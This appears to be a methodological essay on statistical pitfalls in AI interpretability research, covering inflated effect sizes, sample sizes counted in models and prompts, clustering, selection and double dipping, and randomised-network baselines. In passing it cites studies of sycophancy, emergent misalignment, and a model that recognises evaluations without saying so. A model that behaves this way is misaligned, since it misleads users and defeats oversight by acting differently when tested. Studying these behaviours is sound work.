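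In cancer biology, poor experimental controls are a serious alternative to selective publication as an explanation for why effects shrank. None of the 15 original animal experiments reported blinding, which keeps researchers from knowing which animals received the treatment, and only one reported assigning animals to groups at random. Researchers who know which animals they treated can consistently overestimate an effect, even if they publish every result. Only 12% of the positive effects from animal experiments were statistically significant again on replication, compared with 54% of those from non-animal experiments. Errington and colleagues could not test whether blinding would have helped, because too few of the original experiments reported it. The original effects were also smaller in the animal experiments, which would make them harder to replicate even with better controls.

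### The decline effect and the Proteus phenomenon

The decline effect is a pattern in which the evidence for a claim weakens as studies accumulate. The parapsychologist Joseph Banks Rhine coined the term in the 1930s, when his apparent evidence for extrasensory perception disappeared over time. People sometimes use the term interchangeably with the winner's curse, which is a cause of the pattern because it inflates the first estimate.

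The winner's curse can produce a decline effect, but so can a real change in what researchers measure. The drug timolol, for example, seemed to become less effective against glaucoma over the years. Early trials had enrolled patients with advanced disease, who had more room to improve, and later trials enrolled milder cases. Both sets of trials could have been accurate. The winner's curse should cause most of its drop between the first study and the first repeat that wasn't selected for its result. If the estimates keep falling steadily through many large studies, the decline probably has another cause.

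In 2005, John Ioannidis and Thomas Trikalinos reported that early replications in molecular genetics often contradicted a striking first report. They called this the Proteus phenomenon, after a Greek god who could change shape. Their explanation also involves selection, in this case of which replications get published. Once a claim is famous, a result that contradicts it is easier to publish than a modest confirmation.

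The two kinds of selection bias estimates in opposite directions. In the 40-prompt flattery example, the true effect is 10 percentage points and the significant first reports average 24. If journals then accept only replications that find no increase, the published replications will average about −5 points. Readers will think the effect has vanished or reversed, though it is still 10 points. Later studies, which are less subject to either kind of selection, should fall between those two averages.

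The Proteus phenomenon can't explain much of the drop in effect sizes that the large projects found, because they reported every replication they completed. It is a greater danger in a young field with few replications, where a surprising failure attracts more attention than a partial success.

### Brain imaging and genetics

Brain imaging is probably the closest parallel to the study of activations. In both fields, researchers take thousands of measurements inside a complicated system and look for the ones that correlate with some behaviour. Mackenzie reports in *Neuroscience findings often can't be replicated* (2026) that the findings of several foundational imaging studies did not hold up in follow-up research.

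In *Reproducible Brain-Wide Association Studies Require Thousands of Individuals*, Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) used scans from about 50,000 people to correlate features of the brain, such as the thickness of the cortex or the connections between regions, with traits such as cognitive ability and mental health. The median correlation was about 0.01. Only about 1% of the correlations exceeded 0.06, and the largest that replicated was 0.16.

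A typical imaging study had about 25 participants. With a sample that small, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be significant, which is two and a half times the largest correlation that replicated. If the true correlations were like those in the big datasets, every significant result was a large overestimate. Detecting a correlation of 0.06 with 80% power takes about 2,200 people for a single test, and more for a search across the whole brain. Marek and colleagues found that replication rates began to improve only when samples reached the thousands.

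These figures apply to differences between people. Experiments that compare the same person's brain in two conditions often find much larger effects and can work with far fewer participants. Interpretability includes both kinds of study. Steering one model and comparing its replies with and without the added direction is more like a within-person experiment. The warning from brain imaging applies more directly to studies that correlate an internal measurement with behaviour across many models or characters, since these are more like studies of differences between people.

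Geneticists met the same problem earlier and changed how they worked. In a candidate-gene study, researchers picked a gene that seemed biologically plausible and tested whether one of its variants was more common in people with some condition, often in a few hundred participants. Border and colleagues checked 18 of the genes most studied for depression in samples of 62,000 to 443,000 people (*No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses for Major Depression*, 2019). As a group, those genes were no more closely associated with depression than other genes.

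Geneticists had largely replaced such studies by then. International consortia pooled their samples and tested variants across the whole genome, with a significance threshold of 0.00000005, or about 5.5 standard errors. Leading journals also came to expect replication in an independent sample. Because researchers choose the variant before they look at the second sample, they can use that sample to estimate the variant's effect without the inflation that a strict threshold causes.

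## How many prompts, concepts and models a claim needs

The argument's first premise, that early estimates are noisy, seems doubtful for interpretability because data is easy to collect. Running a prompt costs much less than scanning a brain, and a single layer of a model computes thousands of numbers for every word.

The sample size for a claim is counted in whatever the claim generalises over, such as prompts or models. "Steering makes this model more flattering" generalises over prompts, so a team can make the estimate as precise as it likes by running more of them. "Steering makes language models more flattering" generalises over models, so ten thousand prompts to one model are still a sample of one. The thousands of numbers in an activation don't enlarge the sample either, because together they make up one observation.

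### Which noise more prompts remove

Suppose a team wants the average effect of steering across models and concepts. It tests M models and C concepts, using N different prompts per condition in total, with one reply to each. The variance of its average (the square of the standard error) is roughly

variance = σ²(models)/M + σ²(concepts)/C + σ²(prompts)/N

Here σ(models) is the standard deviation of the true effect across models, and σ(concepts) is the same across concepts. The last term combines differences between prompts with the randomness of the replies. The formula leaves out the terms for interactions, such as a concept that steers well in only one model.

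More prompts shrink only the last term. In the flattery example, σ(prompts) is about 61 percentage points, which is why 100 prompts per condition gave a standard error of 6.1. Suppose also that the true effect varies with a standard deviation of 8 points between models and 6 between concepts. With 3 models, 5 concepts and 300 prompts per condition, the standard error is 6.4 points. Using 30,000 prompts per condition reduces it only to 5.4. Testing 12 models with the original 300 prompts reduces it to 5.0, so quadrupling the number of models helps more than multiplying the number of prompts by 100.

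Those standard deviations are invented, but Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) measured real ones for a different outcome, originality, in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. They asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle, with 10 versions of the prompt and 100 replies to each. Differences between models accounted for 41% of the variance in originality, differences between prompts for 36%, interactions between the two for 12%, and randomness in the replies for 11%.

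A study of originality might use 3 models, 10 prompts and one reply per prompt. With these figures, collecting 100 replies per prompt would cut the variance of the overall average by 2%. Using ten times as many prompts would cut it by 22%, and using four times as many models would cut it by 60%. The benefit of each change depends on the outcome being measured. For the number of ideas in a reply, randomness accounted for 34% of the variance and prompts for 4%, so extra replies would be more useful in a study of one model.

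These percentages don't carry over directly to steering. A steering experiment compares each model with itself, so a model that is always flattering doesn't distort the result. The relevant variation is in the *effect* of steering from one model to another. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that this variation is large. It tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, where earlier papers had used only a handful of models. Many of the models showed no improvement, and some got worse.

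So the first premise is weak for claims about a single model and strong for claims about models in general.

### Prompts that resemble one another

The last term of the formula assumes that the prompts are independent. In practice, researchers often write a few questions and then paraphrase them, or collect many replies to each. The results for one question tend to be similar, so they contain less information than the same number of results for separate questions. The statistician Leslie Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to this problem, measures the loss:

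design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the average number of observations in each group, or cluster, and ρ is the correlation between observations in the same cluster. The effective sample size is the total number of observations divided by the design effect.

Suppose the 100 flattery prompts in each condition are 20 questions in five wordings each, and the correlation between results for wordings of the same question (ρ) is 0.5. The design effect is then 3, so the 100 prompts give about as much information as 33 independent ones. The standard error rises from 6.1 points to 10.5, power falls from 38% to 16%, and the average significant estimate rises from 16 points to 26. If the team ignores the clustering and keeps the usual threshold, a direction with no effect will appear significant about 26% of the time instead of 5%.

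The same formula applies to activations. A team that records activations for 200 words in each of 100 replies has 20,000 activations. If the correlation (ρ) between activations from the same reply is only 0.1, these are worth about 960 independent ones. However long a reply is, it is worth at most 1/ρ independent observations, or 10 in this case.

Miller measured how much related questions increase the standard error in three standard tests of language models. He used clustered standard errors, which add the covariance between questions in the same cluster to the ordinary variance. In DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. In MGSM, which translates 250 maths problems into ten languages, it was 1.88 times as large, so the 2,500 questions gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones. In RACE-H, another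 reading test, the ratio was 1.10. Because the ratio varies this much between tests, researchers have to measure it for their own prompts rather than borrow it from another study.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) applies this reasoning to persona directions. Training a model on bad advice in one area can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. Nadaf found a small set of persona directions in a model and removed them from its activations throughout such training. This lowered the share of misaligned replies to unrelated questions from 27.7% to zero.

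Nadaf counts each distinct question once, however many paraphrases and replies it has. In one part of the study, 5,200 judged replies come from 8 questions. In the part that produced the 27.7% figure, 2,100 replies come from 83 questions, and the 95% interval runs from 21.3% to 34.6%. Treating the replies as independent would have given an interval of about 25.8% to 29.6%, less than a third as wide. This mistake is hard to spot because it doesn't change the estimate.

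Many researchers seem to underestimate their standard errors. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors reported in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. An effect that appears to be 2.5 standard errors from zero would then be only 1.0 to 1.5 away. Correcting this now takes little work, since the free software library *evalci* (2026) computes clustered standard errors and power for model evaluations.

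### How many prompts for a claim about one model

The flattery example needs about 290 independent prompts per condition for 80% power. Halving the effect roughly quadruples that number, because the required sample size varies inversely with the square of the effect. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% takes about 1,090 prompts per condition.

Using the same prompts in both conditions can reduce these numbers, and so can collecting several replies to each prompt. Miller's formula covers both:

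n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²(A)/K + σ²(B)/K) / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference the team wants to detect, K is the number of replies per prompt in each condition, and ω² is the variance of the true difference across prompts. The variances of single replies to a given prompt in the two conditions are σ²(A) and σ²(B). The 1.96 sets the significance level and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%.

In one of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions, increasing the replies per question from one to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Even an unlimited number of replies would reduce it only to 6.6, because ω² doesn't depend on K. To detect a smaller difference, the team needs more questions.

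Some researchers remove the randomness by making the model always choose its most probable word. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise, because it can increase the differences between questions. If a model answers some questions correctly 60% of the time and others 40% of the time, this turns those rates into 100% and 0%. In an example where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the variance between questions triples.

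Noise in single replies can produce a striking result that disappears on repetition. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a comparison of two versions of a coding agent on five tasks. One version led by 0.054, mostly because of a 0.300 lead on one task. When Jarmak ran every task three times, the overall lead fell to 0.0035 and the lead on that task, which had come from one unusually low score, vanished.

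For claims about training, the random seed is another unit of sampling. The seed sets a network's starting values and the order of its training data. If the claim is that a kind of training produces a certain feature, one training run is a sample of one. Jarmak cites advice from reinforcement learning to do at least 20 pilot runs just to estimate how much the results vary.

### How many examples a steering direction needs

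A steering direction is also an estimate, because researchers average it over a sample of contrasting examples. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how the estimate depends on the number of examples. For each of 36 behaviours in one model, Llama 2-7B-Chat, Braun computed a reference direction from 500 pairs of examples, then computed directions from random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, drawing 25 subsets at each size. Braun compared these directions with the reference by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. For most behaviours, the similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150.

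The subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference, so these figures are slightly too high. One can correct for this if the pairs are independent. Let s be the variance of the individual differences, added up over all dimensions, divided by the squared length of the true direction. The similarity between a direction from n pairs and the reference is then about

√[(1 + s/500) / (1 + s/n)]

A similarity of 0.95 at n = 150 pairs implies that s is about 24. The similarity to the true direction is then 1/√(1 + s/n), or 0.93. Two teams that each collect 150 fresh pairs should get directions with a similarity of 1/(1 + s/n), or about 0.86. A somewhat different direction in a replication is therefore not evidence of an error.

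Directions for behaviours that were hard to steer settled more slowly, so researchers need the most examples where the effects are smallest. Braun also tried seven formats for the example prompts, which produced distinct directions that steered about equally well. A direction that has settled in one format may therefore still differ from the direction in another.

Perhaps 50 to 150 examples are enough to build a usable steering direction, even if more examples would still change it somewhat. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) studies reasoning models that often fail to finish their answers after researchers remove many of their weights. Steering one of these models raised the share of finished answers on a coding test from 34% to between 53% and 58%, and 50 examples per class worked about as well as 100 or the full set. In *VSPO* (2026), which uses steering during training, the quality of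 a direction rose quickly over the first 100 to 150 pairs and then levelled off. Measuring a direction's effect precisely usually takes more prompts than building it.

The *length* of the difference between the two averages can also mislead. *What Can We Actually Steer?* reports that this length shrinks as the number of examples grows, even though steering improves, and suggests regression to the mean as the reason. The length can shrink without any selection, because random error points in arbitrary directions, and in a space with thousands of dimensions it nearly always makes the difference longer. With s at 24, a difference computed from 15 pairs would be about 1.6 times its true length, and one from 150 pairs about 1.08 times. A team that uses this length to measure how strongly a model represents a concept will see it shrink in a larger study, even if every team publishes all its results.

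### How many models for a claim about models

When a claim is about models in general, each model counts as one observation. Suppose steering works in three models out of three. If the true share of models in which it works is p, the chance of three successes is p³. The lower limit of the exact 95% interval is the value of p that makes this chance 2.5%, which is 29%, so steering could still fail in most models. Raising the lower limit above 50% takes six successes out of six, and raising it above 90% takes 36 out of 36.

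The average size of an effect is just as uncertain. For three models, the 95% interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the average. If steering raises flattery by 4, 10 and 16 points in three models, the average is 10, the standard deviation is 6, and the interval runs from about −5 to 25. With ten models and the same average and standard deviation, it would run from about 6 to 14.

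Three models can be enough when they agree closely. Effects of 29, 30 and 31 points would give an interval from about 27.5 to 32.5. This assumes that effects follow a bell curve across models, which three models are too few to check. If the method fails completely in one model in five, a random sample of three will include none of the failures about half the time.

Correlations across models need more. Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025), in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, give the standard formula for 80% power:

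n = 3 + [(1.96 + 0.84) / atanh(r)]²

where atanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. A true correlation of 0.5 takes 29 models, and one of 0.3 takes 85. With ten models, a correlation has to exceed 0.63 to be significant, so if the true value is 0.5, every significant estimate in the right direction is too high. This is the same situation as in brain imaging, with models in place of people.

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) shows how much the sample needed depends on the claim. Six models judged whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine under four conditions, for a total of 4,800 judgements. Accuracy fell in all six models when the user contradicted the model's first answer. If each model counts as one observation, the exact confidence interval for the share of similar models that would get worse starts at 54%, so this is decent evidence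 that most of them would.

Jittham also tested whether models that were more inclined to call reviews genuine gave in less often. Across the six models the correlation was −0.16 (P = 0.77), with a 95% interval from about −0.86 to 0.75, so the data are consistent with a strong relationship in either direction. The 4,800 judgements do little to narrow that interval because the correlation has only six data points, one per model.

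More prompts help a correlation indirectly, by making each model's measurements more reliable. If the two measurements for each model are noisy, the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by √(R₁R₂), where R₁ and R₂ are the measurements' reliabilities, the share of each one's variance that reflects real differences between models. With reliabilities of 0.7, a true correlation of 0.5 is observed as 0.35, and the number of models needed rises from 29 to 62. Running enough prompts brings that number back to 29, but no lower.

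The same arithmetic applies to concepts. If a paper demonstrates a steering method on three traits and claims that the method works for traits in general, it has the same problem as a paper that uses three models. But concepts are much easier to add than models. Braun's 36 behaviours are enough to give a fairly precise average for behaviours of that kind in that one model.

### Small counts and zeros

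Some claims rest on an event never occurring in the sample. If an event has probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n. Suppose a team compares its flattery direction with ten random directions, and none of them has as large an effect. The exact limit is 26% (the approximation gives 30%), so the team can't rule out that a quarter of random directions would do as well. Getting the limit down to 5% takes about 60 random directions.

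The trials have to be independent here too. Nadaf found no misaligned replies after removing the persona directions. Treating the 2,100 replies as independent would give an upper limit of 0.14% on the rate of misaligned replies. Counting the 83 questions instead gives an upper limit of about 3.6% on the share of similar questions that would have drawn a misaligned reply in the same test. Neither limit applies to other models, because Nadaf tested only one.

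The usual formula for a confidence interval fails when every prompt gives the same result. If all 20 of a team's prompts produce flattery, the estimated standard error is √(1 × 0/20), or zero, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small tests with known true rates. Intervals based on the normal distribution and bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed data, were both too narrow. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

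Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval too cautious. They recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely. For 20 out of 20, both run from 84% to about 100%, while the exact interval starts at 83%. The choice matters more for very small samples. For three models out of three, Wilson's interval starts at 44% and the exact interval at 29%. Both are below 50%, so neither establishes that the finding holds in most models.

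Clustered standard errors also need many clusters. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, these errors were too small when data were scarce, and only a Bayesian model of the clusters gave accurate intervals at every sample size. *GYROval* cites a common rule of about 50 clusters and notes that when the clusters are 11 to 20 models, tests at the 5% level give false positives 8% to 12% of the time. A team that has only eight questions and corrects for clustering may still be overconfident.

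### When there aren't enough models

Interpretability researchers may reply that a requirement of, say, 29 or 36 models is unrealistic. They need access to a model's internals, which companies don't provide for their most capable models, and a complicated behaviour may exist in only a few open models. Some methods also need expensive preparation for each model, such as training a sparse autoencoder.

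Simple steering experiments can be run on many models, as Da Silva and colleagues did with 36, but related models aren't independent. If the responses of models from the same family have a correlation of 0.5, then 36 models from 14 families have a design effect of about 1.8 and provide about as much information as 20 unrelated models. Adding a model from a new family is therefore more useful than adding a fourth size of the same model.

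If only a few suitable models exist, a team can also reduce sampling error by testing a large share of them, because that error comes from the models left out. If there are 20 suitable models and the team tests 10 at random, the model term in the variance formula halves. If it tests all 20, the term disappears. This reduction applies only to claims about those 20 models. Most readers also want to know about next year's models, and today's models are not a random sample of those, however many there are today.

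Researchers with very few models should treat their results as descriptive and limit their conclusions to the models they tested, as *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends. The reason, according to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), is that replies from one model share the same parameters and training history, so they aren't comparable to answers from different people.

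A narrow claim can still be valuable. If a company finds a direction that controls deception in a model with millions of users, the finding is useful even if the direction doesn't exist in other models. One model is also enough to show that something *can* happen. A null result in a second model doesn't contradict a claim about the first.

Narrow claims are less interesting, so authors have a reason to state a claim broadly in the title even when they state it carefully in the methods section. A paper whose title refers to "language models" needs a sample broad enough to support a claim about language models in general.

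We derived the minimums below from the formulas above, and they are not an established standard. We assumed 95% confidence, 80% power for claims that involve detecting an effect, independent units, and a team that reports every unit it tested.

| Claim | What to count | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Something can happen in a model | Models | 1 |
| Steering raises a behaviour from 20% to 30% in one model | Prompts per condition | 290 |
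| Steering raises a behaviour from 20% to 25% in one model | Prompts per condition | 1,090 |
| A direction has settled, for one model and one prompt format | Pairs of examples | 150, or more if the behaviour is hard to steer |
| Fewer than 5% of random directions do as well | Random directions | 60, with none doing as well |
| An effect occurs in most models (or for most concepts) | Models (or concepts) | 6 out of 6, or 8 out of 9 |
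| An effect occurs in at least 90% of models | Models | 36 out of 36 |
| The average effect across models, to within half a standard deviation | Models | 18 |
| Two properties have a correlation of 0.5 across models | Models | 29 |
| Two properties have a correlation of 0.3 across models | Models | 85 |

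## Where selection enters an interpretability study

The sample sizes in the table above are for a team that reports everything it tested. Many teams don't, often for good reasons. Someone who wants to steer a model has to find a layer where steering works, and few readers want to see graphs of the settings that had no effect. But every choice that leads to a published number can favour large results (premise 2 of the argument), even if nobody intends it.

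### The choices in a typical study

Suppose the team in the flattery example is starting from scratch and has to decide at which layer to add the direction, and how strongly. Teams can't easily work this out in advance, so they try different layers and strengths. *What Can We Actually Steer?* tested 50 behaviours and found that the distance between the two average activations was almost no help in predicting how well a direction would steer.

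*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) clearly describes how its researchers chose where and how strongly to steer a model that can recognise tests without saying so. They tried eleven groups of layers at three strengths. For each steering direction, they kept the combination that most changed how often a certain marker appeared in the model's replies, provided accuracy on a set of questions stayed within 5 points of normal. They measured the marker on about 200 prompts, so if all 33 settings were equally good, luck could make the best one look about 7 points better than it really was. When they steered the model towards treating prompts as tests, they searched with prompts they kept out of the evaluation, so this luck should not affect the final result.

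*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) instead chooses steering strengths by the overall quality of the steered text. This should inflate the measured effect less, unless "quality" includes how strongly the text shows the concept.

The team must also decide which activations to use, such as those at the last word of the prompt or an average over the reply. Researchers who record brain waves similarly have to choose which time windows to analyze. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* commends one study for admitting that its researchers chose the windows after looking at the data. It says researchers often spend months alternating between preliminary graphs and preliminary tests, until they lose track of which came first.

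Selection is harder for readers to see when it happens in the choice of concept. A team may have settled on flattery after failing to steer a model's sarcasm and modesty. If the paper doesn't mention those attempts, readers will overestimate how well the method works on traits in general.

Choosing prompts can create an apparent effect where none exists. A team might drop the prompts that draw flattery without steering, since steering can't add anything there. Suppose every prompt has a 20% chance of a flattering reply and steering has no effect. Once the team drops the prompts whose unsteered reply was flattering, the unsteered rate among the rest is 0% by construction. The steered replies are fresh samples, so about 20% of them will be flattering, and steering will seem to add 20 percentage points. The team could catch the mistake by running the remaining prompts again without steering.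 *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives a similar example from neuroscience, in which researchers group neurons by their activity before a treatment and then find that the quiet ones became more active.

Researchers also choose which metric to report. Braun measures steering in three ways: the average change in the model's preference for the target answer, the share of prompts on which steering backfires, and how much the preference rises as the steering gets stronger. A direction can have a good average and still backfire on many prompts, so a team that reports only the average may overstate how well the steering works.

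Teams sometimes use a judge model to pick the replies they build a direction from, as Lu and colleagues did for their characters. If the same judge then scores the steered replies, the direction may partly reflect that judge's particular way of labeling flattery, and another judge or a human might find a smaller effect.

Finally, the team picks an example reply for the first figure. This choice doesn't change any measurement, but the example may be what readers remember, and it could easily be the most striking of several hundred replies.

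### How much these choices can change a result

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested how far the choices researchers make when they look for a circuit can change what they find. Mahale studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences like "When Anna and Tom met, Tom gave the book to" with the right name. Mahale varied seven choices, using only options from published code, and ran 15,840 combinations. Mahale then used fixed rules to turn each circuit into a statement about which layers perform the task and how many components take part. The plan was registered in advance, with an abstract drafted for either outcome.

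Of the combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Two of these chosen at random led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement was that the behaviour is in the early layers (41%), followed by the late layers (28%). Sampling noise caused little of this disagreement. Fixing the random sample of prompts reduced it by about 0.1 percentage points, while fixing the metric reduced it by 14.

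The metric also determined whether there was anything to report. Under Mahale's rule for accepting a circuit, almost every combination passed when the metric was how much performance dropped without the circuit, but 78% failed when it was how well the circuit performed alone. A researcher who finds nothing with one metric therefore has a reason to try another.

Having a lot of room for selection does not show that anyone uses it to get larger effects. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) provide some evidence that the room for inflation can be small even when the findings vary a lot. They searched for a circuit that a model uses to complete a phrase such as "from 1732 to 17" with a later year. Six of their seven settings gave circuits with nearly the same error, 0.19 or 0.20. Yet the overlap between these circuits and a typical one,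 meaning the share of connections in either circuit that appear in both, ranged from 9% to 100%. A team that picked the setting with the lowest error would gain almost nothing in measured performance, but its choice would largely determine which circuit it described.

Resampling the data also changed the circuits. Across three models and three tasks, circuits from resampled versions of the same dataset overlapped by 56% on average. This is partly because the search keeps connections with high scores, and the scores are noisy. When they were estimated with a common fast method, a connection's score often varied between inputs by more than its average. A connection that barely makes it into the circuit therefore probably scored high partly by chance.

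### Choosing and measuring on the same data

Selection inflates a measurement when researchers use the same data to choose what to report and to measure it. Statisticians call this circular analysis or double dipping, and it caused a well-known dispute in brain imaging.

Some researchers had reported correlations above 0.8 between people's personality or emotions and the activity of small regions of their brains. In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) thought such high correlations were implausible. Both measurements are noisy, so even a perfect relationship should have given an observed correlation of only about 0.75. Vul's team asked how the results in 55 papers had been calculated and received replies for 53. In 28 of those 53, the researchers had selected voxels whose activity correlated with the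 trait, then reported the correlation in those same voxels.

Vul and colleagues simulated pure noise for 10 people with 10,000 voxels each and kept the voxels with a significant positive correlation at p < 0.01. With 10 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to pass, so selecting voxels this way guaranteed a high reported correlation and produced convincing graphs.

Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues demonstrated the problem with real brain scans in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*. People looked at pictures of objects while doing one of two tasks, and the researchers tried to work out the task and the type of object from brain activity. They used all of the data to choose the voxels, and only then split it into halves for training and testing. They got both right more than 90% of the time, but they did equally well on random numbers.

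Choosing the voxels without the test data lowered accuracy on the random numbers to chance, 50%. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, but accuracy for the type of object fell only to about 75%. So the finding about the task had been an illusion, and the finding about object type was real but exaggerated.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one circular analysis in 57 of the 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. Another 20 papers didn't give enough detail to tell. The researchers did not conclude that all 57 were wrong, because the circular step may have made little difference or may not have affected the main claim. Yarkoni (2009) accepted that brain-imaging correlations were grossly inflated but mainly blamed small samples combined with strict significance thresholds. Either way, the remedy is to measure the effect on data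 that weren't used to choose it.

Such data are called held-out data, and they work because luck in the data used for selection doesn't carry over to them. In the flattery example, the best of 30 settings shows an effect of about 30 points on the prompts the team used to choose it. On fresh prompts, it averages about 10 points, which is its true effect.

An activation contains thousands of numbers. When there are at least as many numbers as examples, a probe can almost always separate any two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. So interpretability researchers usually hold out some text from training and test their probes on it. But if they test a probe at every layer on that text and report the best layer, they have used the text to choose the layer, and it is no longer held out. With 300 sentences and 12 layers, probes that guess at random could reach nearly 55% at the best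 layer, if the layers' errors were independent.

*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) shows how to limit selection in a steering study. The researchers fixed 16 persona directions and three predictions before testing them on two new sets of situations, 24 situations in total. The predictions held, except on the second set in one of the three models, where the directions had almost no effect. Separately, the researchers rechecked all of their settings on held-out data, and every setting kept its original classification. Because this is a single careful study, it is weak evidence of how much the average steering result would shrink.

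Fresh prompts are easy to produce, but they have to be new questions, because rewordings of the old ones would share some of the same chance effects. Checking some of the choices also takes more than fresh prompts.

| Choice | How it can favour a large result | Do fresh prompts remove the inflation? |
|---|---|---|
| Layer, token position, steering strength | The team reports the best of many settings | Yes, if the team fixes the setting first |
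| Concept | The team reports only the traits it could steer | Yes for those traits, but not for a claim about traits in general |
| Prompt set | The team drops prompts on which steering did little | Only if the fresh prompts include that kind too |
| Metric | The team reports the measure with the largest change | They remove the luck, but the measure may still be the most flattering one |
| Judge model | The same judge helps to build the direction and scores the replies | No |
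| Example in the figure | The team shows the most striking reply | No, but a randomly chosen example would |
| Decision to publish | The team writes up only the directions that worked | Only if it publishes the fresh result whatever it is |

### What an untrained network would score

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests.

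Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, looked for a similar result in BERT, an early language model from Google. They replaced all of its weights with random numbers, which erased everything it had learned. They then ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations for each sentence. Several of the main axes along which the activations varied correlated significantly with whether the review was positive. A simple probe also predicted this better than chance on sentences that weren't used to train it.

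Some of those correlations could be chance, since 5% of tests on pure noise are significant. But the probe probably succeeds because even a random network turns the same word into similar numbers each time. A sentence containing "terrible" therefore differs consistently from one containing "wonderful", and the probe can learn the difference. The activations do contain this information, but it comes from the text and not from anything the network learned.

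The researchers therefore propose comparing a trained network with randomised copies of itself. They apply the same method to the real network and to B copies with random weights, and calculate

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1)

They tried this on three probing tasks, with 20 randomised copies each.

For film reviews, now with 1,000 sentences, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was significantly better than the randomised copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers remained significant, and the effects were "substantially reduced". Méloux and colleagues graph these reductions but give no numbers for them in the text.

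The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The randomised copies kept the trained model's embeddings, which are the numbers it assigns to each word fragment before the first layer. The embeddings alone beat guessing by about 100 standard deviations of the guessing baseline. By the final layers, the trained model also beat the randomised copies by about 25 standard deviations. These two figures come from different layers and baselines, so they don't measure how much the stricter comparison shrinks the effect, but they do show that a real finding can survive it.

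The test is weak with only 20 copies. The smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer is significant only if it beats every copy. A team correcting for testing 12 layers would need at least 239 copies for any result to pass. The film-review result therefore doesn't show that BERT has learned nothing about sentiment. The later layers' advantage over the copies was growing.

The randomised copies are a null baseline, which is the result a method gives when there is nothing to find. Leaving out this baseline can make an effect look much too large, but this isn't the winner's curse, because it can happen without noise or selection. Suppose a probe detects flattery in a trained model with 80% accuracy, while guessing gives 50% and an untrained network gives 72%. The probe seems to show a 30-point effect, but training accounts for only 8 points. Testing the probe on 30,000 sentences instead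 of 300 cuts the standard error from 2.3 points to 0.2 but doesn't remove the error in the baseline. A direct replication would find 30 points again, and the effect would shrink only when someone compared the trained model with the untrained network.

Researchers who study sparse autoencoders have found the same problem with very large samples. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature, and the researchers scored the description by how well it predicted where the feature was active. In many settings, the trained and random networks scored similarly, although in the smallest models the trained networks did better.

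Most features in the random networks responded to one word or a few words, while those in the trained networks became less tied to particular words in later layers. A high score is poor evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned, but a more specific measure can distinguish the trained networks' features from the random networks' features. Heap and colleagues also mention earlier work on chess, where autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

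In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues left the model unchanged and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. They trained on 500 million word fragments. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did about equally well when the researchers used features to edit what the model knew. One of these baselines is an imperfect control, because its features could move some distance from their random starting points during training. But in a separate test on artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of the four standard designs found only 7% to 9% of them, though they reproduced 71% of the variation in the data.

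Steering studies usually use a random direction as the null baseline. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) recommends a stricter one: raising the probability of the desired answer directly, without changing the model's internal activations. If that works as well as steering, the steering direction may only be making certain words more likely. A random direction is often too easy to beat, so a team should choose a baseline that tests the simplest rival explanation.

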